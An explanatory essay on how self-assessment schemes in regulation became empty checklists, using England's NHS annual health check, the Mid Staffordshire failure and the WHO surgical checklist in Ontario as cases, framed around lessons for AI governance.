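# How Self-Assessment Schemes in Medicine, Finance and Aviation Became Empty Checklists, and What AI Governance Can Learn

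## What is a self-assessment, and when has it become an empty checklist?

In a self-assessment, an organisation's staff, or people it directs, judge whether it meets a standard of safety or quality. Hospitals grade their own care, banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and employees of aircraft makers approve parts of their employers' designs. Regulators accept these judgements and often require them. Some self-assessments have become empty checklists, meaning that staff still complete the forms but the results no longer track safety or quality.

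AI governance also relies on self-assessment, since AI developers do much of the testing of their own products. The question is whether these assessments would reveal a danger if one were present, or are turning into paperwork. If they are turning into paperwork, it matters which safeguards from older fields, often adopted after an accident, would also work for AI.

### The vocabulary

*Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, reduces the subject to four questions: how should a thing perform, how does anybody know that it does, who says so, and will it still perform that way next week? Most of the terms below differ in who says so. Each can be illustrated with a sausage factory.

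| Term | Meaning | In the sausage factory |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A list of steps or items to tick off | A worker initials a sheet each time she reads the cold-store thermometer |
| Self-assessment | An organisation's own judgement of whether it meets a standard | The managers go through the hygiene rules and conclude that the factory meets them |
| Self-declaration | A self-assessment that the organisation publishes or sends to a regulator as a formal statement of compliance | The firm signs that conclusion and files it with the food agency |
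| Internal audit | A check by the organisation's own auditors, who stand apart from the people doing the work | Head office sends two auditors to compare the sheets with the thermometer |
| Outside audit | An examination by a body that is not part of the organisation, whoever pays for it | A supermarket that buys the sausages sends an inspector |
| Certification | A formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or person meets a standard | A certification company examines the factory's food-safety system and issues a certificate |
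| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | Engineers set out, with test results, why a leak from the new ammonia refrigeration plant would not endanger staff |

When the law requires proof that a product meets its requirements before sale, the procedure is called conformity assessment, and either the maker or an outside body carries it out, depending on the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, classifies assessors by their relation to what is being assessed. The first party is the organisation that provides it. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The classification depends on who controls the work, so a consultant who conducts an internal audit on a company's behalf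 and under its control is doing first-party work, even though she belongs to another firm.

Writers on AI use the same words differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, defines a second-party auditor as a contractor and a third-party auditor as someone with no contractual relationship to the company. The difference has already caused a dispute over an audit that the hiring-software company pymetrics paid for of its own product. Several pymetrics employees co-wrote the resulting paper, and many researchers objected in an open letter to the company marketing the work as a third-party audit. Yet Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, points out that the auditors had published their contract and budget, that they were paid before delivering results, and that the company had no right to edit the findings. Readers can't learn about either the company's ties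 to the auditors or these safeguards from the label "third-party". "Outside audit" is a deliberately loose term that doesn't specify how independent the auditor is.

A manufacturer's own declaration that its product meets requirements is appropriate in some cases. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, describe it as the usual choice when a failure would have minor consequences, when there are suitable penalties for selling a failing product, or when the product can be removed from the market. For children's products, the US regulator goes further and requires independent testing, which it backs with fines, import checks and recalls. On this account, much of a self-declaration's credibility depends on what happens when it turns out to be wrong.

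### Why regulators choose self-assessment

Regulators could in principle do the assessing themselves, but Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain why they often prefer not to. A regulator can prescribe equipment and procedures, limit results such as the amount of pollution leaving a chimney, or require each firm to study its own hazards and write its own plan for controlling them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning requirements work best where firms differ greatly and results are hard for the regulator to measure.

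Their everyday example is meat. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, known as "poke and sniff", which is poorly suited to finding bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The firm charts every stage of production and lists what could go wrong at each. It then picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each. It decides how often to check the limit and what to do after a breach, and it keeps records throughout. The firm needs no prior approval for the plan, but inspectors may read the plan and the records, take samples and make their own measurements.

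The first argument for such a scheme is that the people who run a production line know more about its risks, and about cheap ways to control them, than a visitor does. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to regard rules they wrote themselves as reasonable, and so to follow them, and that firms with some freedom may find better methods than a regulator would have prescribed. Finally, a manager who has to collect information on the harm her factory could do may start to care about it.

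Self-assessment also appeals to regulators because they have too few inspectors. Coglianese, writing separately on food safety, observes that too many facilities process food for government inspection alone to be adequate. In workplace safety, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule in 1992 that makes firms handling dangerous chemicals analyse their own hazards. Together with its state partners, it expects to have about 1,720 inspectors in 2026, or one for every 84,000 workers, according to an inspector general's report summarised by AIHA (2026), an association of workplace-health specialists. SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges* cites the same report's count of 11.6 million worksites. If every inspector visited one site each working day, visiting them all would take about 27 years, so the shortage that makes self-assessment attractive also leaves hardly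 anyone to check the answers.

### The case on both sides

For AI, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, compared self-assessment with independent evaluation in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), drawing on comments from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups. It saw advantages in self-assessment because developers have access to the relevant material and gain discipline from measuring their own practices against a protocol. It also judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones and noted that outside evaluators will often start from them. In its view, how much internal evaluations improve a system depends on how the company shares the results internally and how much management cares.

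However, the agency noted that people may judge their own organisation more leniently than an outsider would, and that the results often stay private. It concluded that both kinds of evaluation are important and that self-assessments alone are unlikely to be enough.

Publication has a possible drawback as a remedy. BSA, a software trade association, told the NTIA that compulsory disclosure would lead firms to examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. The argument serves BSA's members, but it is hard to dismiss, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a frank internal report against the company. ARC, a research group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a compromise for companies that cannot safely give outsiders access. Such a company would state publicly which capabilities it tests for, how it tests, and what it would do if it found them.

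The finding on maturity warrants some caution because the commenters the NTIA cited for it were three technology trade associations, the US Chamber of Commerce and the software company Workday, all of them either firms that would face examination or bodies that represent such firms. They may well have been right, since independent auditors of AI had no agreed standards, but internal audits are not good merely because good external ones are scarce.

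Self-assessment can change what a company does. Amazon made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats this case as an exception, since companies generally don't disclose their internal results. Bogen cites research in which companies often failed to act on bad results from their internal evaluations, and warns that an organisation free to choose its own tests may choose the ones it expects to pass. She also distinguishes developers, who want to launch the product, from an internal audit team, the last of the "three lines of defence" in corporate governance, which may have an incentive to reduce business risk even at some cost to immediate profit. Both produce self-assessments, but that incentive is a reason to trust the audit team's more.

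### Three signs of emptiness

A completed assessment is useful only if it could have had a different result. Suppose 10 out of 100 factories are dangerous. If an assessment passes all 90 safe factories and one of the dangerous ones, a factory that passes has a 1 in 91 chance of being dangerous. If it passes all 100, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as before the assessment.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity "probatively blind" when it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. They write that an activity which demonstrates safety sometimes would not have revealed danger, though regulators typically assume it would. Their test is whether the activity changed what decision-makers believed, not whether the belief was correct, because that is usually clear only in hindsight.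 The test is difficult to apply because beliefs are hard to observe, and researchers have to infer them from what people did or later said. An outsider judging a scheme in operation needs something easier to count. Three kinds of evidence qualify, and none depends on a theory of why schemes decay.

A back-check is an independent repeat of part of an assessment, done to test whether the original was accurate. A declaration that a back-check contradicts is a misdeclaration, whether the cause was dishonesty or error. Every scheme produces some misdeclarations, so it is more useful to compare organisations that declared compliance with those that admitted a breach. If inspectors find as many faults in one group as in the other, the declarations don't help identify which organisations comply. Inspectors who visit suspicious cases will find more misdeclarations than they would in a random sample,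 so the resulting rate does not describe the scheme as a whole.

Another kind of evidence comes from direct observation, when an observer sees that staff did not complete a procedure they reported completing. Researchers call the match between the reported procedure and the actual one implementation fidelity. In the sausage factory, low fidelity might mean that someone entered the whole week's temperatures on Friday, in the same pen and the same hurried handwriting. People tend to behave better when they are watched, so these studies probably understate the gap between what staff report and what they usually do. That makes a large gap strong evidence of an empty checklist, and a small gap less reassuring than it seems.

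Last, completion may be unrelated to outcomes. Factories with perfect records may make as many customers ill as factories with patchy ones, but an empty checklist is only one possible explanation. If nearly every factory reports full completion, there are too few incomplete records for a useful comparison. If illness is rare, a small study can miss a real benefit. The procedure may also be so badly designed that it does no good even when staff follow it exactly, and then better compliance will not help. Someone has to observe the work to tell a useless procedure from a useful one that nobody carries out.

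### Why a disaster is not proof

A catastrophe in an organisation with immaculate paperwork is weaker evidence of an empty checklist than it appears. Imagine a thousand factories that each develop one serious fault in a year, and a self-assessment scheme that catches 95 percent of those faults. If the other fifty all cause accidents, investigators will find a complete, signed assessment in every file and may reasonably think the scheme is worthless. They never see the 950 faults that staff found and repaired, because they investigate only accidents.

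Research that starts from accidents has the same problem. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed claims in 44 major accident reports about what safety audits could have done, and identified nine kinds of failure. Some audits had focused on paperwork at the expense of operations, and some had praised the organisation's performance while missing the threat. The list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often audits with the same defects were followed by no accident, because every case in the sample ended in one.

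Hindsight also distorts the judgement of individuals. Dekker (2002) urged investigators to reconstruct how people's decisions made sense at the time before asking what they ought to have known. Testimony is of limited help because, as Rae and Alexander remark, a witness who says "I should have known" reveals more about her state of mind after the accident than before it.

Accident inquiries are still among the best sources on self-assessment because investigators can often read internal documents and question staff. They sometimes discover that somebody ticked a box for a test that nobody ran, which would be evidence of an empty checklist even if there had been no accident. Similarly, a clean safety record is weak evidence that a self-assessment works. A factory with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year has about four chances in five of getting through a decade without one,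 even if its self-assessment is empty.

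## How accurate were English hospitals when they graded themselves?

Between 2005 and 2009, every trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) graded itself once a year in a scheme called the annual health check. A trust is a public body that provides care under a board of directors, for example by running a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. The scheme is unusually informative because inspectors later tested some of the self-declarations.

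### How the annual health check worked

The Department of Health wrote 44 core standards on matters such as hygiene, child protection and patient records. Each spring a trust's board declared whether the trust had met each one over the past year. The form left no room for explanation. The board had to keep its evidence ready for inspection but did not have to submit it. Patients' forums, council committees and other local bodies could comment on the draft, and the trust had to publish their comments unedited.

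The regulator, the Healthcare Commission, compared the declarations with its own data. For 2006/07 it held more than 1,200 items of information from over 60 sources, including death rates and surveys of patients and staff. Its statisticians used this information to estimate how likely each trust was to have claimed compliance with standards it did not meet. Inspectors then visited the 10% of trusts that looked most suspect and another 10% chosen at random. They usually checked the five most doubtful standards and could investigate further if they found a breach. A trust lost points for a misdeclaration. In October the Commission published a rating for the quality of each trust's services, from "excellent" to "weak", and another for its use of resources.

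The scheme therefore penalised false answers, checked answers against data and selected some trusts for visits at random, whatever their statistics. Its weakness was that inspectors mostly read documents on visits. Robert Cleary, who headed this part of the Commission's work, gave staff training as an example. Inspectors would expect to see a training programme and a list of who had attended, but they would not ask the nurses whether the training had been any good. The Commission discouraged its assessors from visiting NHS wards, but expected them to make unannounced visits to wards in private hospitals.

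Many of the standards encouraged this approach because they required a trust to have a system but not to show that it worked. Ian Kennedy, who chaired the Commission, had objected to this while the government was drafting the standards. Lord Warner, a health minister, believed that good outcomes were impossible without good process. One standard required trusts to have systems for telling patients how to complain. In the first year only 22 of 570 trusts admitted falling short of it, though Marcia Fry, a Commission official, believed that many others knew they did this poorly and had relied on the standard's literal wording.

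### What the trusts declared

Most trusts nevertheless did not claim to meet every standard. Day (2006) reported in *Three in five NHS trusts in England fail on basic care* that just over a third claimed to meet all 44 in the first round. A quarter admitted failing at least four, and ten trusts admitted failing 14 or more, which counted as failing overall. The NHS Confederation, which represents managers, defended these admissions, arguing that care would improve only if hospitals were honest about its quality (*NHS managers urged to be honest about quality of hospital services*, Public Finance, 2006).

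Trusts rated themselves more favourably over time. By 2009 half of all trusts claimed full compliance, according to the Care Quality Commission (2009), which had just replaced the Healthcare Commission. Much of the rise came from primary care trusts, which organised local services such as general practice. Among acute trusts, which run general hospitals, the share claiming full compliance rose from 34 percent in the first year to about 46 percent and then stayed there for three years.

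The regional figures are harder to explain. In the North West, 70 percent of trusts declared full compliance, compared with 18 percent in South East Coast. In South Central, the share doubled in one year, from 29 to 58 percent. These figures cover every kind of trust. Care may have differed between regions, but some boards may also have judged themselves more strictly than others.

There is some evidence that declarations depended on how closely boards examined their own trusts. The standards on which declared compliance fell most in 2009 included child protection, acting on safety alerts and learning from incidents. The regulator had recently examined all three in depth, and it suggested that its scrutiny might have led trusts to check their own practice more closely. If so, scores fell because trusts were assessing themselves better, and a trust that never checked could keep reporting full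 compliance.

The final scores for the same year moved differently from the declarations. The share of acute trusts scored as having "fully met" the standards fell from 69 to 59 percent in the ratings that the Care Quality Commission (2009) published in October, after its checks. Trusts could evidently earn that score despite a few lapses, since only about 46 percent had claimed full compliance in June. Either worse care or tougher checks could explain the fall.

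### What inspectors found when they checked

After the first round, the Healthcare Commission lowered the ratings of 55 of the 570 trusts because of its inspectors' findings. In the second round, it made 85 visits and corrected the declarations of 17 trusts, four of which came from the random sample. If half the visits were random, as the scheme intended, inspectors found misdeclarations at about one in ten of the randomly chosen trusts and about three in ten of those they suspected.

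The figure from the random sample is the better guide to trusts in general, but it is based on only four cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 23 percent. It also counts only the errors that inspectors noticed in the handful of standards they checked, mostly by reading paperwork, so it misses any false answers on the other standards.

In March 2010, a television investigation made a much higher figure public. The BBC's *Hospital self-assessment queried* reported that inspectors had checked 4 of the 44 standards at 28 acute trusts the year before. Nine trusts had wrongly declared compliance with one of the four, six with two and two with three. In total, 17 of the 28 trusts, or about 60 percent, had wrongly declared compliance at least once. The error rate was lower when counted by individual answers, with 27 of the 112 checked, or 24 percent, found to be wrong.

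The 60 percent can't be generalized to all English hospitals, because the regulator had been choosing about half its visits on suspicion, and the BBC did not report how many of the 28 trusts came from that group. Inspectors may also have raised the rate by checking the most doubtful standards, as they had in earlier years. But they left 40 standards unchecked at each trust, so some of the 11 trusts that passed may have made false declarations on those. If the inspectors were right, at least 17 of England's 146 acute trusts, or about 12 percent, misdeclared something that year.

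The inspectors' findings are themselves open to question. Peterborough's trust had got three of the four standards wrong, but its chief executive, Nik Patten, told the BBC that the shortcomings were in documentation, not in care. The inspections did judge documents, so a good service with bad files could fail them. In South Staffordshire, for example, commission staff saw that one of the primary care trust's hospitals had been rebuilt to meet the standards, but they marked the trust non-compliant because it could not produce the right papers. The trust received a rating of "weak" in 2007.

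A spokesman for the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, said in *CQC comment on Panorama programme* (2010) that it never took declarations at face value and that its own inspections had exposed the discrepancies. He added that some trusts declared inaccurately because they were unclear about what a standard required. If so, some boards were not dishonest, but a patient choosing a hospital would still have been misled. Brian Jarman, a professor who calculated hospital death rates, told the BBC that patients did not realise the published ratings relied on hospitals' assessments of themselves.

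Managers in the scheme mostly liked it. In a survey of 220 trusts after the second round, 70 percent thought the self-declaration was a good use of staff time and 67 percent thought it had made patients safer. The respondents were assessing their own work, which limits what the survey can prove. Una O'Brien, then a manager at University College London Hospitals, recalled a board that demanded rigorous justification for each answer. Her account suggests that the same form could prompt a serious review in one trust and very little in another.

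### Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran the hospital in Stafford, is the scheme's best documented failure. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, found that patients there suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2008. Over the same period the trust declared itself largely compliant, and the regulator rated it "fair".

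In October 2006 the trust's internal auditors, the firm Bentley Jennison, examined how the board had arrived at the answers in its 2005/06 declaration. They repeatedly asked four directorates for supporting evidence and received none. Officers in three of the directorates had not known that they were supposed to collect any, and were unsure whether some of the published answers were correct. The Healthcare Commission's local assessor, Shelagh Hawkins, had already warned the Commission in July that a damning audit contradicted part of the declaration. The Commission accepted the trust's promise to improve.

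In May 2007 the same auditors reported that the trust had made considerable progress in keeping evidence, and judged that it now had a reasonable process for preparing its declaration. But when the board's audit committee reviewed the draft answers in March 2007, it appears to have checked the accuracy of the admissions of non-compliance and not of the claims of compliance. The board also changed one answer, on whether clinicians kept their skills up to date, from non-compliant to compliant, and the minutes give no clear reason for the change.

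On 30 April 2007 the board declared that it had reasonable assurance of compliance with 41 of the 44 standards, including those on hygiene, clinical audit and learning from incidents. Other evidence from the same months pointed the other way:

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Regulator's review of medicines management, October 2006 | "Weak", with poor results on 13 of 21 indicators |
| Survey of patients treated in 2006 | Among the worst fifth of trusts on whether there were enough nurses and whether staff washed their hands |
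| Trust's own staff survey, reported in May 2007 | Enough staff unwilling to be treated at the hospital to cause the board concern |
| Published death rates, April 2007 | Second worst in the country, after allowing for the patients treated |
| Alerts about deaths in particular conditions or operations, July to November 2007 | Seven alerts, a number the regulator later called unprecedented |

The standards were meant to prevent deaths like Gillian Astbury's that April. She had diabetes and died after nurses failed to give her insulin, although her records said she needed it. The trust's solicitor investigated, found almost no nursing records for her, and concluded that similar failures were happening regularly.

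The cross-check partly worked. Of the items the Commission held on the trust, 903 were as expected, 61 were better than expected, and 77 were worse or carried a negative comment. The bad items included death rates in several groups of patients, which the Commission gave less weight because they were a year old. It still chose the trust for a targeted visit. On 18 July 2007, two assessors from outside the area checked five standards, including clinical governance and a clean environment, and passed the trust on all five.

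The assessors judged whether the wards were clean by consulting about 24 documents, without looking at a ward. One document was a letter from the Commission praising the trust's infection control after a visit in January, when nobody had inspected a ward either. The trust had already cited this letter in its declaration, so the same letter supported the trust's claim and then helped the assessors confirm it. Passing the inspection also meant that the next year's risk calculation would give less weight to the trust's bad indicators.

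The trust's death rates eventually brought inspectors back, although they were ambiguous evidence. The trust blamed errors in how it coded patients' conditions, and an outside review had found mistakes in about a fifth of the coding it checked. Across the country, the Commission's new system had produced some 85 alerts, nearly all with an innocent explanation. But Mid Staffordshire's alerts kept coming, the trust was slow to answer questions about them, and a group of patients' relatives sent in many complaints.

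In late February 2008 Heather Wood, who led the Commission's investigation, arrived unannounced with a surgeon and a senior nurse. They had to rescue a patient who was falling out of bed. In May investigators found that the emergency department had one specialist consultant, when professional guidance recommended at least four, and that receptionists were deciding which patients were most urgent. The same regulator had passed the trust ten months earlier. Conditions may have worsened in the meantime, since one of two emergency consultants had just left, but a doctor who joined the department in October 2007 said it was a disaster when he arrived. Most of the difference between the regulator's two assessments is more likely due to the investigators walking through the wards and speaking to patients and staff.

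The trust continued to misdeclare after the investigation. Inspectors found its next declaration wrong on two of the four standards they checked. That declaration covered the year that ended in March 2009, the month the Commission published its findings.

It is hard to tell how far the 2007 declaration was false and how far it was a correct answer to a bad question. Val Suarez, the trust's medical director, said she would never have supported an inaccurate declaration, but that having a process seemed to be enough for compliance, even if the process did not necessarily work. Wood similarly said that the trust still scored nine out of nine for standards of care in the Commission's records in October 2008 because so many of the standards had nothing to do with what happened to patients. Anna Walker, the Commission's chief executive, accepted that the standards were imperfect but said everybody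 in the NHS knew what they were aiming at. She struggled to understand how the board had reached its judgement.

Francis criticised the trust's inaccurate declaration and said that when the Commission learned of the problem in 2006, it should have treated it as a serious failing in itself and a reason to doubt everything else the trust reported. He considered the reliance on self-declaration the main defect of the assessment process, because a regulator would be unnecessary if every organisation were competent and honest enough to assess itself. He recommended that inspectors prioritise observing care and talking to patients and staff over auditing policies. He did not blame the assessors who passed the trust, because they had done what the system required.

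### The inspections that followed

From April 2010, trusts needed a licence from the Care Quality Commission. The new system still began with a self-declaration, in which each trust stated whether it met the new requirements. In *First wave of NHS trusts registered under new system for monitoring standards* (2010), the commission announced that it had licensed 66 trusts and attached conditions to two, one of which was Mid Staffordshire.

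A larger change came in 2013, after Francis had reported. Mike Richards, the chief inspector of hospitals, led teams of specialists and members of the public through 18 pilot inspections, in which they judged the care they saw frontline staff give. The Care Quality Commission's *Emerging findings from radical new approach to hospital inspection* (2014) summarised the pilots. As the programme grew, newspapers misread its results, much as they might have misread the 60 percent. Full Fact's *'Unsafe' hospitals* describes a headline claiming that four in five NHS hospitals were not safe, although inspectors had mostly visited trusts they considered high-risk, along with some they expected to do well.

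It is unclear whether better observation by inspectors made patients safer. Researchers at the University of York tracked rates of pressure ulcers and falls that injured patients at acute trusts, and found no sudden change in either after an inspection. These two measures cover only part of what inspectors look at. The prospect of a visit might also have gradually raised standards at every trust, which a comparison around the date of each visit would miss. Still, the result does not support the assumption that a visit by experts quickly improves basic nursing care.

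Choosing which hospitals to inspect also proved difficult. The Care Quality Commission, like its predecessor, used statistical risk scores to decide which to visit first. Researchers at King's College London compared the scores with the ratings that inspectors later gave and found that the scores did not predict them. Either the data or the inspectors' ratings were a poor guide to quality, but the comparison does not show which. In both cases, a regulator that relies on such scores to find misdeclarations will send many inspectors to the wrong hospitals.

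Self-assessment returned in 2025, when NHS England, which oversees trusts, asked trust boards to judge their own organisations' capability in six areas, including leadership, quality of care and finance. NHS England staff compare the answers with each trust's record and with information from other bodies before giving the trust a capability rating. The annual health check included a similar comparison, which correctly picked out Mid Staffordshire in 2007 but could not show what was wrong on its wards.

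## Why did the surgical checklist cut deaths in the first study but not across Ontario?

English hospital boards declared their compliance once a year. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's (WHO) safety checklist report theirs at every operation, when someone in the room notes whether the team went through the list. Researchers have watched or recorded many of these operations, so they can compare what staff reported with what they did.

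### Nineteen items and three pauses

The list has 19 items, which the team should go through aloud at three points.

| Pause | What the team covers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | Identity, procedure, site and consent; allergies; a working oxygen monitor; risks to breathing; readiness for heavy bleeding | To catch a wrong patient or missing equipment while the patient is still awake |
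| Time out, before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and procedure again; the surgeon's difficult steps, expected time and blood loss; concerns of anaesthetists and nurses; antibiotics; scans | To give the whole team the same plan and an opening to object |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Name of the procedure; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; faulty equipment; plans for recovery | To avoid leaving a sponge inside the patient, and to pass on what the next carers need to know |

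Some items on the checklist have a factual answer, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, while others are meant to start a conversation. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and an early advocate of patient safety, argued in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the real point of the list is to make everyone in the room feel personally responsible for safety. A tick is poor evidence that they do, because the form looks the same whether the surgeon talked through the risks or mumbled a few words while half the team was out of the room.

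### The eight-hospital study

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) made the list famous. The researchers first tracked 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They then introduced the list in the same operating rooms and tracked another 3,955 patients. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients who had a major complication or died fell from 11 to 7 percent.

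The researchers also measured six basic safety steps. Surgical teams completed all six in 34 percent of operations before they adopted the checklist and in 57 percent afterwards. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent, which could explain much of the drop in wound infections.

The results at individual hospitals are harder to explain. At one hospital in a rich country, staff performed all six steps for 94 percent of patients before and after adopting the list, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may explain the drop. The study also cannot rule out a cause unrelated to the list, because it had no comparison group of hospitals that did not adopt it. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, although the results held whether or not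 an observer was in the room.

The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes by the time the results came out, according to Harvard University's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Atul Gawande, a surgeon and the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklist.

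### What happened in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes how a designated person, often the nurse who fetches supplies and keeps the records during an operation, decided whether the team had completed it. In the first half of 2013, nearly all of 97 large community hospitals reported completing the checklist 99 or 100 percent of the time, and the lowest figure was 91.6 percent.

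David Urbach, a Toronto surgeon, and his colleagues asked each hospital when it had adopted the checklist, then compared the three months before with the three months after. The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. The risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* reports that complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. With 101 hospitals, about five such changes would be likely by chance alone.

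The Ontario study could have missed a modest benefit. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) reports a plausible range of 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher for the odds of death, and 10 percent lower to 3 percent higher for complications. Ontario's hospitals might therefore have prevented many deaths, but they almost certainly did not match the 36 percent fall in complications at the eight hospitals in the first study.

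The result for children was similar. O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, compared a full year before the reporting rule with a full year after it, at 116 hospitals. The complication rate went from 4.08 to 4.12 percent, although hospitals reported using the list in more than 98 percent of operations. Only one child died, in the year before the rule, so deaths were too rare to compare. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that the list may not be able to reduce major complications much further where they are already rare.

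### Reported use and observed use

We don't know how often Ontario's teams actually used the list, because neither study included observation of operations. Researchers have checked elsewhere. Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists* covers an audit in Alberta, Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes sound recordings at an American hospital, and *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading* compares patient notes with direct observation in Australia. The British and Dutch figures below come from Leape's editorial on the Ontario study, as summarised in The Hospitalist.

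| Place | Use according to hospitals | Use according to researchers or auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta | Nearly 100% | 41% |
| American hospital | 97.6% | 73.6% |
| Australia | 100% | 3.5% |
| United Kingdom | Almost universal adoption | 55% for the checks before surgery, 9% for those after |
| Netherlands | Not given | 39% full compliance |

The figures in the last column are not comparable, because an auditor who insists on every item will find far less compliance than one who accepts a fair attempt. Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, cites only the 9 percent for Britain, which seems to make British practice look worse than it was. Still, wherever we have both the hospitals' own figure and an auditor's, the hospitals overstated compliance, sometimes by a wide margin.

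Even a team that goes through every item can do it badly. In recordings analysed for *The Operating Room Black Box*, teams scored 100 percent for compliance at the time out and 98 percent for engagement, but only 61 percent for quality. A hospital that counts completed checklists would see only the compliance score.

### How a form gets completed without the conversation

Surgical teams can fail to use a checklist as intended in several ways at once. In 2011, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario, for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014). Most said that teams skipped parts of the list and used it inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete anyway.

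An Ontario surgeon explained that "nurses are biased to mark it complete" because otherwise the manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead. A surgeon in British Columbia said the list counted as complete if a team did some part of it. People also described surgeons who refused to take part, colleagues who rolled their eyes, and staff who were absent for one or more of the pauses. Nurses often had to lead the discussion, although surgeons traditionally give the orders in the operating room, and some nurses were too shy to speak up. Few hospitals acted when a team skipped the list.

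Some hospitals had rewritten the checklist to suit their existing routines. Staff changed who had to be present or where they did the checks, which could remove the moment when everyone was supposed to talk. On paper, these hospitals complied with their own version of the checklist.

The same people mostly liked the list. They mentioned better use of antibiotics, fewer mislabelled specimens and, in a few cases, a mistake the list had helped them avoid. The sample may not be typical, since only 22 of the 607 physicians invited were interviewed. But those interviewed had little reason to invent stories about their own operating rooms, and their accounts fit what observers saw elsewhere.

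Hospitals can improve how faithfully staff use the checklist. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a hospital study in which each professional led the part of the list closest to their own work, instead of leaving everything to the surgeon. Completion of all items rose from 54 to 97 percent and stayed there for 18 months. After the 41 percent result, Alberta's health service repeated its observed audits every month and sent each hospital its figures. It also counted "good catches", such as an allergy that the team had overlooked until it reached that item. By 2014, observed compliance was above 90 percent.

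In a trial summarised in PSNet's *Remote video auditing*, researchers filmed operating rooms and gave a random selection of them live feedback. Compliance improved in all the rooms, and more in those with feedback. Once every room had feedback, teams passed up to 91 percent of sign-ins and 95 percent of time outs. In both Alberta and this trial, someone outside the team judged whether the team had done the work.

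### How much could poor use explain?

Suppose that full use of the checklist cuts complications by 36 percent, the drop seen in the eight hospitals, and that partial use has no effect. If teams use it fully in 39 percent of operations, the Dutch figure, complications should fall by 0.39 × 36, or about 14 percent. Ontario's fell by about 1 percent. On the same assumptions, its teams would have used the checklist fully in only 1 ÷ 36, or about 3 percent, of operations.

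That 3 percent is only an illustration. The same calculation using deaths, which fell by about 8 percent in Ontario and 47 percent in the eight hospitals, implies full use in around 18 percent of operations. Given the statistical uncertainty in the Ontario data, complications could plausibly have fallen by as much as 10 percent, which would imply full use in about 28 percent. The assumptions behind these estimates are also doubtful, because partial use may well help and more than four in ten patients in the eight hospitals still missed at least one of the six measured steps.

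The size of Ontario's improvement depends on how often surgical teams used the checklist and how well it works, and nobody measured either there. The improvement was much too small for the checklist to have worked as well as the first study suggested and been used as often as the teams reported. The dispute over the Ontario study is largely about whether to trust the first study's estimate of the benefit or the teams' reports of how often they used the checklist.

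### Not used, or not so effective?

Leape and Gawande trust the first study. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, Leape called gaming "universal" and predicted that whoever keeps the record will make sure every box is ticked. He also noted that about 90 percent of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version unchanged, and concluded that their teams had never worked together to adapt it. The interviews weaken this argument, because they suggest that adapting the list could be a way of avoiding the conversation.

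Gawande compared the Ontario research to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He also objected that the study was too small, that it included many operations with almost no risk of death, and that three months was too short. The objections about size and low-risk operations are partly valid for deaths but much less so for complications, where the range of plausible results was narrow. The objection about time is weaker than it sounds, because the eight-hospital team started collecting results in the first week of use and, as Patient Safety Solutions noted, a Dutch study of a more comprehensive set of checklists found large gains over the same three months. However, the Dutch hospitals had spent almost a year preparing.

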